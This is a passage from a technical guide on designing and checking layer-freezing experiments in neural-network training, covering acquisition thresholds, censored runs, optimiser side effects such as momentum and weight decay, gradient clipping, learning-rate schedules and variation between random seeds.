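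To branch a run properly, a researcher needs the full training state. Lin and Wang saved the weights, the optimiser's internal state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data at each branching point. If a researcher reloads only the weights for the frozen run and compares it with an original run that never stopped, the frozen run will also have an optimiser without its accumulated history, different random choices in dropout and perhaps a new data order. Any of these could change the acquisition time, and the measured delay would include their effects.

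Reloading the control run from the same saved state in the same way is safer, because any side effect of reloading then affects both runs. Learning rate, weight decay and batch size should also match. Saha and colleagues kept all such settings identical after the freeze.

### Deciding when a capability has arrived

Saha and colleagues counted a stage as complete at the first epoch at which its accuracy reached 95% and stayed there for the next three epochs. With a(t) for the accuracy at epoch t, the two definitions are

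T = the smallest t for which a(t), a(t+1), a(t+2) and a(t+3) are all at least 0.95

delay = T(frozen run) − T(control run)

They ignored differences of up to 10 epochs. If the control run completes a stage at epoch 300, a frozen run that completes it at epoch 308 counts as having no delay, while one that completes it at epoch 340 has a delay of 40 epochs.

Billa used a threshold of 50%, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the measured delay. Suppose the addition model passes 50% on three-digit sums at step 18,000 in the control run and at step 19,000 with layer 3 frozen. The frozen run then improves slowly and reaches 95% at step 31,000, compared with step 20,000 for the control. The delay is 1,000 steps at the 50% threshold and 11,000 at the 95% threshold. Both are valid, but the first is the delay in getting half the sums right and the second is the delay in getting nearly all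 of them right. A researcher should choose a main threshold in advance and also report the delay at another. Lin and Wang show their results at 75%, 90% and 95%.

Changing the measure can matter more than changing the threshold. Billa also tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, which rises more smoothly than accuracy. The log-probability crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%, so the model was still failing at the task.

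The score also has to stay above the threshold for a while, because a noisy score will sometimes cross it by luck. *Small Enough to Know Everything* used a task small enough that the researchers could calculate the highest accuracy any model could achieve on the test examples. No run's final accuracy exceeded this limit. But when the researchers used each run's best accuracy at any point in training, four results appeared to exceed it, all in the condition with the noisiest test set. A rule that accepts the first crossing has the same weakness as using the best accuracy, because each evaluation is another chance for a lucky score.

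The training budget determines which runs count as failures. A run that ends before the capability appears is censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the acquisition time exceeds the budget. Billa's largest model had not learned the hardest multiplication problems when its training stopped at step 18,000 for lack of computing resources. Models of other sizes learned them between steps 43,000 and 56,000, so the stopped run provides almost no evidence of what the largest model could learn.

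The right budget is often less obvious. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), 11 of 16 runs in one condition learned their task, at epochs between 28,861 and 37,838, and the budget ended at about 40,000. The paper acknowledges that some of the other five might have succeeded with more time, but it keeps the original budget because it was registered before the final experiment. Extending only the runs with disappointing results would make the comparison uneven. Setting the budget at several times the control run's acquisition time makes it less likely that runs will be cut off before they learn. Saha and colleagues allowed 1,000 epochs, about three times what the unfrozen model needed to finish the withheld-potion task.

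### Evaluating often, and evaluating more than one skill

An acquisition time is only as precise as the spacing of the evaluations. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) evaluated its runs every 200 epochs, so each recorded time could be up to 200 epochs later than the true crossing. A delay is the difference between two such times, so a recorded delay of 200 epochs could correspond to a true delay anywhere from almost 0 to almost 400. This error is tolerable in runs of 50,000 epochs, but the same spacing would have hidden most of what happens in the Alchemy task. Saha and colleagues could use a tolerance of 10 epochs because their rule used the accuracy at every epoch.

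Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate events look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks two kinds of attention behaviour in saved checkpoints of Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. One kind continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and the other directs a large share of attention to the first token. Both seemed to appear at 6 billion training tokens, but according to the paper, finer checkpoints might reveal two distinct transitions. This matters when a freezing experiment tests whether a block supports one skill but not another that appears at about the same time.

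Billa evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. This saves storage when little is changing, but a frozen run may learn the skill late, when the gaps between checkpoints are wide. Both the control run and the frozen run therefore need frequent evaluations for as long as either might cross the threshold.

At every checkpoint, Billa scored the model on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 1,000 examples for each combination. A freezing experiment also benefits from testing several tasks and difficulty levels at every checkpoint. If freezing layer 3 delays addition by 11,000 steps and delays sorting, copying and multiplication by a similar proportion, the freeze has probably slowed learning in general. The freeze can also affect skills the model already has, because other blocks may change more when one block cannot. As described earlier,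 Peng and colleagues found that how much old memory a model kept while learning something new depended heavily on which weights were free to change. A model might learn three-digit sums on time but lose its ability to do two-digit sums, and a researcher who measured only the new skill would record no effect.

### Plasticity windows in the Alchemy model

A plasticity window is the stretch of training during which freezing a given block still delays a later capability. Saha and colleagues looked for the windows of all four layers and the embedding, using three seeds. In the withheld-potion task, the long delays and outright failures described earlier affected the last skill learned, choosing the correct half. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage also delayed learning to choose the right stone within the half, but by less. For both skills, later freezes caused shorter delays,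 until freezing had no noticeable effect.

Freezing the embedding mattered much less. It did not noticeably delay the choice of the right stone and had a limited effect even on the choice of the half.

Part of this pattern is true by construction. Every window must close by the time the control run completes the skill, because a freeze after that point cannot delay it. We would also expect the delay to shrink as less learning remains. The informative measurement is how long before completion a window closes. If the control run learns to choose the correct half at epoch 320 and freezing a layer at epoch 250 no longer delays this, then the other blocks can finish learning the skill without further change in that layer. Freezing the same layer at epoch 120 might prevent the skill altogether.

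The researchers repeated the sweep on two other versions of the task. In one, the model is given the effect of each individual potion and must predict the result of a sequence of two to five. In the other, it is given only the results of sequences and must infer the effect of a single potion. Freezing transformer layers caused noticeable delays in both, and the embedding often had a shorter window than the layers, though not for every skill and sequence length. These results are in an appendix that may be missing from the paper's first version (November 2025), so the latest version is the safer one to consult.

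Work on timing goes back at least to Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), who borrowed the idea of a critical period from the study of animal development in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They temporarily degraded the input to an image network and found that some early deficits did lasting harm to a skill, while others, such as turning the images upside down, had no lasting effect after further training. All the weights kept learning during these deficits, whereas freezing stops one block from learning and leaves the data unchanged, so it can link a critical period to a particular part of the network.

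### Failed runs and the average delay

If a frozen run never completed a stage, Saha and colleagues entered its delay as 1,000 epochs, then averaged the delays over the seeds. That value is assigned rather than measured. If the control run took 300 epochs and training stopped at 1,000, the failed run's delay is known only to exceed 700 epochs, and it may be infinite.

Suppose three frozen runs have delays of 40 epochs, 60 epochs and a failure. The average is (40 + 60 + 1,000) / 3, or about 367 epochs, which describes none of the three. Two runs were slightly late, and one never arrived. An average of 367 could equally come from three runs that were all about 367 epochs late, which would be a different finding about the layer. If each control run took 300 epochs, the same three results could be summarised in several ways:

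| Summary | Value | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, with the failure entered as 1,000 | 367 epochs | Depends on an invented number |
| Mean delay of the successful runs, with their count | 50 epochs, 2 of 3 runs | Misleading if the count is left out |
| Median delay | 60 epochs | Unknown if most runs fail |
| Mean time without the skill, up to epoch 1,000 | 567 epochs, against 300 in the control runs | Depends on the budget |

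*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* reports the mean time of the successful runs, with their count, and the restricted mean, which counts each run's time only up to the end of the budget. The restricted mean also uses a fixed number for each failed run, but that number is the time the run actually went without the skill. The 267-epoch difference in the example is therefore a lower bound on the average delay. Lin and Wang instead show each run separately in a grid, with failures as grey cells. With more runs, a researcher can plot a Kaplan–Meier curve, as *Small Enough to Know Everything* does. The curve estimates the share of runs that have not yet acquired the skill at each point in training, and a censored run counts as lacking the skill only for as long as the researcher observed it.

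With three seeds, the simplest solution is to report all three results. Averages are a poor basis for ranking the layers in the Alchemy study, because a single failure adds about 333 epochs to a mean of three, far more than a typical short delay. The ends of the plasticity windows are more reliable, because an average delay below 10 epochs is very unlikely to include a failure. The other two runs would have had to finish hundreds of epochs early to offset it.

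### Choosing the runs that learn fastest

The second problem arose before any freezing, when Saha and colleagues chose to analyse the successful runs that converged earliest. That choice makes sense for describing the stages, since a failed run doesn't have all of them, but it biases the baseline for measuring delays. The fastest of many runs probably owes some of its speed to a lucky combination of seed and settings. A frozen run has the same luck until the freeze, but may lose some of it afterwards because its training follows a different path. Some of the delay might therefore appear after any disturbance of similar size. The small effect of freezing the embedding is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the embedding is much smaller than a layer.

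The low success rate is a more serious concern. Only about 7% of the hyperparameter settings (learning-rate schedule, weight decay and so on) led the unfrozen model to the last stage of the withheld-potion task within 1,000 epochs, although all of the settings led it to the first two stages. Even without freezing, then, the model usually fails to learn to choose the correct half, which is the skill most sensitive to freezing.

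A poorly chosen weight decay can cause the same delays and failures as a frozen layer. Saha and colleagues' results show this in the version of the task where the model infers the effect of a single potion from sequences. With sequences of three potions, the unfrozen model learned every component at a weight decay of 0.1, learned one component late at 0.01, and remained stuck for all 1,000 epochs at 0.001. With sequences of two potions, 0.001 was the best value.

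Freezing a quarter of the weights changes the training problem, so the best settings may change too. When a frozen run fails under settings chosen for the unfrozen model, the layer may have needed to change, or the frozen model may have needed a different learning rate. To separate these explanations, a researcher can repeat the failed runs with several other settings, ideally tuning them as much as the control.

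The study supports the claim that, in a small model and under settings that made unfrozen learning fast, the transformer layers had to keep changing for some time after the first stage for the model to learn the later skills on schedule. It does not establish that each layer is indispensable. The version with sequences of two potions would be a better place to look for outright failures, since the unfrozen model completed all the stages under every setting tried there.

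### The cost, and a cheaper design

For the simplest task, the sweep took 300 runs and up to about 174 hours of computing, or about 35 minutes per run. With five blocks and three seeds, 300 runs are enough for 20 freeze times per block.

Most of those runs are unnecessary if the aim is to find where each window ends. A researcher could first freeze each block at only four times, for instance 0, 50, 100 and 150 epochs after the first stage. With three seeds, that is 60 runs. If freezing a block at 50 epochs causes a delay and freezing it at 100 does not, the window ends somewhere between them, and at most three more freeze times will locate the end to within 10 epochs. For five blocks and three seeds, this second step takes up to 45 runs. All 105 runs would take about 61 hours, roughly a third of the original time.

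This shortcut assumes that later freezes do less harm than earlier ones, as they did on average in the Alchemy model. One or two extra freezes well outside the suspected boundary would test the assumption. Before the search begins, the researcher must also set a rule for what counts as a delay at each step, such as at least two of three seeds being more than 10 epochs late.

Stopping successful runs early saves more compute. An unfrozen Alchemy model finishes the withheld-potion task by about epoch 320, so if a frozen run keeps pace with it, the remaining 680 epochs would add little information. However, a skill may disappear after it has passed the threshold. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* tracks such relapses, and most of its standard sweeps stopped a run early only after accuracy had passed 99% on both training and test data. Continuing a few runs to the full budget would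 show whether relapses are common enough to matter.

A researcher with a definite hypothesis about one layer does not need a sweep. Testing three freeze times with ten seeds requires 30 frozen runs and 10 control runs, which would take about 23 hours at 35 minutes each. This design does not map every layer, but it has more than three times as many seeds for the comparison of interest and leaves computing time to retune any frozen runs that fail.

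## Checking that only the intended thing was frozen

A measured delay is evidence about a block only if the block stayed constant and freezing it changed nothing else in the training procedure. Either condition can fail without an error message. A block with zero gradients may keep changing for thousands of steps, and freezing a block completely can still change the size of every other block's updates.

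### Frozen weights that still move

Most transformers train with a version of Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, one update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m / √v

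Adam's usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If a researcher freezes a block by setting its gradient g to zero, the momentum m shrinks by only 10% per step, so the next update is about 0.9 of its former size, the one after that 0.81, and so on. Together these equal about nine full-sized updates, and 90% of this movement happens within 22 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, they can move a weight by about 0.0027. This error is small for a freeze of many thousands of steps, and it stops growing.

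Weight decay does more damage because it never stops. In AdamW, the version of Adam most common for language models, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, whatever the gradient is (PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* gives the full rule). According to Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, language-model training typically uses λ = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the factor is 0.99997 per step, and over 10,000 steps

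0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the "frozen" weights shrink by about 26%. A feed-forward part multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, so its output could fall by about 45%. That is closer to a slow ablation than to a freeze.

Plain Adam handles weight decay differently, and the result can be worse. PyTorch's *Adam* adds λθ to the gradient before computing m and v. If the true gradient is zero, only this term remains. Once the older gradients have decayed out of v, dividing by √v can turn the term into nearly full-sized steps towards zero.

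The remedy is to give the optimiser no gradient at all. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, an optimiser still takes a step when a weight's gradient is zero, but skips the weight when its gradient is `None`. Neither momentum nor weight decay then changes the weight. PyTorch now clears gradients by setting them to `None` by default, so it is usually enough to turn off gradient tracking for the block (`requires_grad = False`) and clear the gradients before the next step.

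Code that departs from this default can still change frozen weights. In the forum thread *Parameters with requires_grad = False are updated during training*, a user turned off gradient tracking for a layer partway through training and found that its weights kept changing. A reply attributed this to momentum and weight decay. Another thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, demonstrates the problem with a single weight and a learning rate of 1. Adam moved the frozen weight from −2.61 to −3.19 when its gradient was zero, but left it at −3.19 when the gradient was missing. The optimiser skips a weight only if its gradient is missing, whether or not the weight is marked as frozen. The distinction matters for published work too, because at least one study of an encoder language model froze layers by zeroing their gradients.

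That thread recommends leaving frozen weights out of the optimiser. This works well when the freeze starts with the run, but it is risky when branching from a checkpoint. PyTorch matches saved optimiser state to weights by their order, without checking that they belong together, so if the list of weights has changed, one weight could receive another's momentum. It is simpler to load the complete optimiser state into both runs, then turn off gradient tracking for the block and delete any gradients it still has.

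Freezing a single attention head needs another method. Programs usually store the weights of all the heads in a layer in one array, and an array cannot lack a gradient for only some of its values. The researcher can save the head's values and copy them back after every optimiser step, as the forum thread *Updating Selected parameters in each epoch* suggests. *What Should We Freeze?* froze individual weights this way in its 32-bit runs, and confirmed that they were bit-identical before and after training.

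Every freezing experiment should include that comparison. The researcher saves a copy of the block at the freeze and subtracts it from the block at the end. The largest absolute difference must be exactly zero. Running the same check after 100 steps catches most mistakes with little compute. By then, leftover momentum has moved the weights nearly as far as it will, and weight decay at the settings above has shrunk them by 0.3%, which is easy to detect.

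Weights that are meant to learn may also stay fixed. Many language models are trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format with coarse spacing between neighbouring values. If an update is smaller than half that spacing, rounding discards it. *What Should We Freeze?* estimates that at a learning rate of 0.0001, typical updates disappear for weights with a magnitude above about 0.031. In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, this affects 35.2% of the feed-forward weights. Halving the learning rate raises the share to 63.2%.

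If the weights are stored in a lower-precision format, small updates can be lost to rounding. A control run may then unintentionally leave much of the block unchanged, which would make the explicit freeze seem to have less effect. The researcher can check what share of the supposedly trainable weights changed. Keeping the master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

### Clipping and the size of other blocks' updates

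Training programs often clip gradients to prevent occasional very large updates. PyTorch's `torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_` treats all the gradients as one long vector and calculates its length, the norm. If the norm exceeds a set limit, the function scales every gradient down by the same factor.

Suppose clipping limits the total gradient norm to 1, the block's gradient has a norm of 3, and the rest of the network's gradient has a norm of 4. The total norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides every gradient by 5 and reduces the norm for the rest of the network to 4/5 = 0.8. If freezing the block removes its gradient from the total, the total norm falls to 4, and the norm for the rest of the network after clipping is 4/4 = 1.0, which is 25% larger than before the freeze.

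With plain gradient descent, the other blocks would then take steps 25% longer while clipping continued, which could hide part of a delay. Adam largely cancels such a constant rescaling because, as Kingma and Ba point out, multiplying every gradient by a factor c multiplies both m and √v by c, leaving their ratio unchanged.

The cancellation takes time when the factor changes during a run, because m adjusts within tens of steps while v needs thousands. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, derive the size of the temporary effect for a gradient that is otherwise constant. If the gradient grows by a factor k after t₀ steps, the update n steps later is larger than it would have been by a factor of

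Fₙ = [1 + (k − 1)a₁] / √[1 + (k² − 1)a₂]

where aⱼ = (1 − βⱼⁿ) / (1 − βⱼᵗ⁰⁺ⁿ)

If a freeze at step 2,000 makes the other blocks' gradients 25% larger, their updates peak at about 23% above normal some 40 steps later. The excess falls to 7% after 1,000 steps and 2% after 2,000. In total, it moves those blocks about as far as 200 ordinary steps would. This hardly matters if the delay is 11,000 steps, but it could cancel a delay of 200. The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, because real gradients vary and clipping may apply only on some steps.

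To check for this effect, the researcher can log in both runs the total norm before clipping and the share of steps that were clipped. If clipping is frequent and the block contributes much of the norm, the program can keep calculating the block's gradient, include it in the clipping and delete it just before the optimiser step. In the example, the rest of the network then gets 0.8, as it did in the control run. This takes extra time because the program calculates a gradient that the optimiser never uses.

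### Shared weights, normalisation and dropout

Freezing an embedding can freeze the output layer too, because many language models use the same matrix to score possible next tokens, an arrangement called tied embeddings. A delay in learning after the freeze might come from either use. Comparing the number of trainable weights before and after the freeze helps reveal unexpected sharing. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 768 numbers per token, the embedding matrix has 38.4 million weights. If the count falls by that amount and the model still has a separately named output layer with no trainable weights of its own, the two are tied. Separating them would allow a cleaner test, but only if the control run also used the separated version.

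Some parts of a network change without gradients. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, keeps running averages of the mean and variance of its inputs, which it updates whenever data passes through in training mode. At PyTorch's default setting, each batch replaces 10% of the old average, so 22 batches replace about 90%. Freezing the layer's weights doesn't stop these updates, so the comparison before and after training has to cover the averages as well as the weights.

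Transformers normally use normalisation that keeps no running averages but still has trainable gains, which multiply the normalised features before they enter a block. A researcher has to decide whether to treat those gains as part of the block. *What Should We Freeze?* left them trainable in its language models and froze the ones in front of attention in its vision model. In the language experiment where it measured their influence, changes in the gains accounted for about a millionth or less of the change in the frozen units' inputs. The choice may matter more in other experiments, so a paper should report it.

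Dropout raises a different problem. At a rate of 0.1, it sets a tenth of the activations to zero and scales up the rest by about 11%. Some researchers put a frozen block into evaluation mode, which switches its dropout off, so the later blocks receive a less noisy signal than in the control run. The frozen block also stops drawing random numbers, which may change the dropout pattern in every later block.

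Comparing the two runs' losses on the first batch after branching, before either has made an update, catches many of these differences. Both runs still have the same weights at that point. If they also have the same data, random state and mode, their losses should match, up to small numerical differences on some hardware. A clear mismatch means that the freeze, or the way the program reloaded the checkpoint, has changed something besides the block's updates.

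### Learning rates before and after a freeze

Most language-model training starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, and then lowers the rate over the rest of the run. A block that stays frozen through warm-up skips the low learning rates at the start. With a linear warm-up of 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, a block that was never frozen gets its first update at a rate of 0.00000015, while a block released at the peak starts at a rate 2,000 times higher. This also affects how to interpret a study, discussed in the next section, that used freezing during warm-up.

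The way the researcher froze the block can make its release even more abrupt. If the optimiser received zero gradients for 10,000 steps, both m and v have shrunk almost to nothing. When a real gradient arrives, m recovers faster than √v does. Kingma and Ba identify this as the case with the largest jump: the first update is

(1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2

times the learning rate. If the following gradients point the same way, the same equations give about 6.5 times the learning rate by the tenth step. A block can therefore suffer damage on release, and the researcher may mistake this for harm from the freeze. Resetting the block's optimiser state and giving it a short warm-up of its own avoids the jump. Logging how far the block moves in its first 100 steps after release shows whether the remedy worked.

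Learning rate decay also affects permanent freezes. Suppose that in the addition example the rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 40,000 steps. The control run acquires three-digit addition at step 20,000, when the rate is 0.00015. The frozen run acquires it at step 31,000, when the rate is 0.0000675, less than half as high. The remaining opportunity to learn has shrunk even more. At step 20,000, the remaining steps are equivalent to 5,000 steps at the starting rate, and at step 31,000 they are equivalent to about 1,000.

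If freezing a block slows learning slightly at first, it can cause a long delay or an apparent failure, because the rest of the learning happens at a lower learning rate. This is more likely when the rate falls to zero than when it stops at 10% of its peak, as is common. Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero produces better language models when training is long enough to use the computing budget efficiently, so a researcher who chooses the schedule that gives the best final model may make delays harder to interpret.

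For a freezing experiment, a constant learning rate after warm-up is easier to interpret, even if it lowers final performance somewhat. If that is impractical, the researcher can repeat both the control and frozen runs with a longer schedule. The control needs repeating because stretching the schedule changes the learning rate at earlier steps. Adding steps to the end of a failed run gives it no further chance to learn if its learning rate has already decayed to zero.

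Reloading can also introduce an error in the learning-rate schedule. According to the PyTorch documentation, creating the scheduler after loading the optimiser's saved state overwrites the learning rates in that state. Plotting the actual learning rate at every step, for each group of weights in both runs, would reveal the mistake.

### Fixed weights, changing inputs

A block can pass every check so far and still behave differently by the end of the run than when it was frozen, because its inputs can change. *What Should We Freeze?*, published in September 2026, measured how much this matters when a trained model learns a new task and should keep its old abilities, and calls its approach Guarded Freezing.

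In the paper's terms, a frozen core is a chosen set of units whose weights stay fixed. It is protected only if no path leads from a trainable weight into it; otherwise it is exposed. A protected core keeps computing the same thing for the same external input throughout training, provided normalisation doesn't change.

The clearest test used VGG-8, a small convolutional network that had learned to recognise 20 kinds of object and then had to learn to read digits. The study froze 70% of the units, choosing those that contributed most to the layer's output. In one version it cut the connections from trainable units into the frozen core, and in the other it left them in place:

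| Frozen core, 70% of units | Old-task accuracy with incoming connections cut | Old-task accuracy with connections left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the largest contributions | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| Units chosen at random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Accuracy on the digits was about 81% in all four cases. Guessing among 20 objects would give 5%, so the exposed core of important units had become almost useless for the old task, although its weights had not changed. Protecting a random core did not help much either, because it lacked much of the computation the old task required.

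These figures are averages over 20 transfers. The learning rate was fairly high, which makes the contrast large. Training the whole network at one-twentieth of that rate, with nothing frozen, preserved 32.6% accuracy on the old task. This is far more than the exposed cores preserved, but less than the protected core of important units did.

The residual stream makes protection difficult in a transformer, because cutting a connection between two feed-forward units leaves all the other routes through the stream open. After a vision transformer learned a new task, its image-recognition accuracy fell from 72.8% to 4.4% with such connections cut and to 3.0% with them in place.

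The study also traced where the changes came from in a language model with a frozen core of feed-forward units. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change in what the frozen units computed from their inputs, and trainable feed-forward units for 27%. The other 24% came from frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had. A frozen block can therefore still pass changes on to the next one.

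To reduce the changes travelling along paths it could not close, the study froze all the attention weights, then the feed-forward weights whose updates would most disturb later computation. It scored each weight by its drift-value, which is the average squared input to the weight multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the following computation amplifies a change.

Qwen3-1.7B then learned 150 invented facts. Its old abilities were measured by its lowest accuracy on any of three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. That accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.3% when every weight could change. Freezing attention raised the final accuracy to 35.6%. Also freezing 35.2% of the feed-forward weights raised it to 42.6% when those weights were chosen at random and to 50.2% when they were chosen by drift-value. The model learned about 99% of the facts each time. An older score based on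 the gradients of the loss did about as well, at 51.1%, so the result supports careful selection more strongly than it supports drift-value in particular.

A freezing test of capability acquisition remains valid when the frozen block's inputs change, because it tests whether the block's weights must change. The other blocks may legitimately learn to use the fixed block differently. However, the absence of a delay in learning does not show that the block's function stayed the same, since other layers may have given it new inputs that made its old weights useful for the new skill.

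The researcher can save a small set of test examples and record the block's inputs and outputs on them when it is frozen and again at the end of training. Feeding the old inputs into the block at the end should reproduce the old outputs, confirming that its mapping from input to output stayed fixed. The difference between the old and new inputs shows how much the rest of the network has changed what the block receives. Freezing everything before the block as well would keep its inputs constant, but the experiment would then test whether that whole part of the network has to change.

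### A short checklist

1. Before the freeze, list every weight, shared matrix, normalisation gain and stored average that counts as part of the block. Check that the number of trainable weights falls by the expected amount.
2. Load the complete training state into both runs, turn off gradient tracking for the block and delete its existing gradients. For part of an array, restore the saved values after every step.
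3. Compare the two runs' losses on the first batch, before any update.
4. After 100 steps and at the end, confirm that the frozen weights and stored averages have changed by exactly zero. Confirm that the other weights are changing.
5. Log the gradient norm, the share of clipped steps and the actual learning rate in both runs.
6. If the freeze is temporary, reset the block's optimiser state at release, warm up its learning rate and record its first movements.
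7. Record the block's inputs and outputs on the same examples at the freeze and at the end.

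## Telling an effect from differences between random seeds

Even when a freeze passes every check, the measured delay depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually acquire a capability at different steps, and the gap can be as large as the delay a researcher hopes to attribute to a frozen block.

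### Why the same model learns at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured this variation in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the prompt contained a string of digits, then repeated it without the last digit, which the model had to supply. They searched the saved checkpoints for the first one where the model's most likely next token was correct.

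All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but at different times. At smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds had not learned it when training ended at step 143,000. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Three other tasks showed the same pattern, including the one described earlier, where the model must continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John".

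The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart. At the same time, some attention heads began attending to the relevant tokens. To test whether this shift in attention caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model lacked little besides the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely.

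A synthetic task shows that learning can be delayed until a model's attention settles on the right inputs. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. There are 560 possible sets of three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in jumps. In the one jump the researchers examined closely, two heads began attending to the right bits for one output. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct bits, the model learned almost at once.

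Abrupt learning makes acquisition times noisier because most of a run may pass before a sudden improvement that could come early or late. As an extreme case, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right pattern at each step, however long it has already trained. The average wait is 10,000 steps, but one run in ten finds the pattern within about 1,050 steps and one in ten needs more than 23,000. Two unfrozen runs differing only in their random seeds would be at least 12,000 steps apart about 30% of the time.

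Real training is usually more regular than this, because a model can make progress before the jump. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that transformers often learn an easier part of the task first, such as the final carry in multi-digit addition. The variation between seeds can also be small. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the acquisition time was typically 8% of its mean, and 18% in the worst case, where the network nearly failed to grok within the budget.

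If the mean is 20,000 steps and the standard deviation is 8% of that, the difference between two unfrozen runs has a standard deviation of about 2,300 steps. A delay of 14,000 steps would then be hard to explain by luck, though it would be unremarkable in the constant-chance example. Researchers therefore need to measure the spread on their own task, preferably before starting any frozen runs.

When training runs have a fixed budget, those that learn a capability later can look less able to learn it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds per model size and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one, so an average accuracy of 50% could be far from the accuracy of nearly every run. The split remained when they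 replaced accuracy with a continuous score, so the accuracy threshold had not created it.

### Billa's freezing experiment

In roughly the first 1,000 steps of training, the activations collapsed into a few dimensions, most strongly in the layers nearest the output, and later recovered. Billa froze layers to test whether changes near the output drive this process. If they do, freezing the output layer during the collapse should do more harm than freezing the input layer.

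In the main test, a two-layer transformer with 405,000 weights learned eight tasks together over 100,000 steps. Billa froze one whole layer at its random starting values for the first 1,000 steps, then released it. The learning-rate warm-up covered the same 1,000 steps, a confound described in the previous section. The table shows acquisition times at the hardest level of each task. Its last column gives the times for the same model with nothing frozen, taken from the study's main results.

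| Task | Control run | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen | Unfrozen model in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 800 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Reversing | 700 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Comparing numbers | 300 | 900 | 600 | 400 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Three-digit addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 | 16,000 |
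| Two-digit multiplication | never | 84,000 | never | never |

With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, both freezes delayed it. The first seed's results alone would suggest that addition needs early changes in the output layer and that early changes in the input layer hinder it. A six-layer model with 7.4 million weights showed no consistent difference between the layers. Billa concluded that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence that the process starts at the output.

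The last column supports that caution. The unfrozen model learned three-digit addition at step 19,500 in one table and at step 7,500 in the other. This 12,000-step gap is nearly as large as the reported delay. Measured against the faster run, the two freezes would have delayed addition by 26,000 and 4,000 steps. So freezing the input layer appears to either speed up or delay addition, depending on which unfrozen run is the control.

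Billa reports a typical spread of 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds on the harder tasks, so a gap of 12,000 steps is unusual. Three-digit addition may be noisier than the other tasks, or the two unfrozen runs may have differed in more than their seeds. The two unfrozen times agree for modular arithmetic, but the results on that task don't support the prediction about the output layer. Freezing the input layer delayed learning by 2,500 steps, while freezing the output layer delayed it by only 500.

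The multiplication result is equally hard to interpret. Only the run with a briefly frozen output layer learned the hardest problems, but with one such run and two unfrozen runs, this is very weak evidence for or against the freeze having made the capability possible. The successful run passed the 50% threshold at step 84,000 of 100,000, when the schedule had cut the learning rate to about 6% of its peak. An unfrozen run could have finished just below 50% and counted as a failure.

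Freezing the output layer delayed all seven tasks that the unfrozen model learned, whichever set of unfrozen times is used for comparison. But all seven results come from a single frozen run, so they are not independent, and an unlucky run could be slow on every task. A 1,000-step freeze could also delay the five easiest tasks, which the control run learned within 1,800 steps, just by taking away training time.

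### Pairing runs by seed

The remedy is to repeat the experiment with several seeds, calculate the delay separately for each seed's pair of runs, and analyse those delays. A seed that makes both runs slow then has little effect on the result. If acquisition times have a standard deviation of σ in each condition and a correlation of ρ within pairs, then

standard deviation of the delay = σ √(2(1 − ρ))

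With σ = 3,000 steps, the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs is about 4,200 steps if the runs are uncorrelated and 1,900 if their correlation is 0.8. The higher correlation gives the same precision with a fifth as many pairs.

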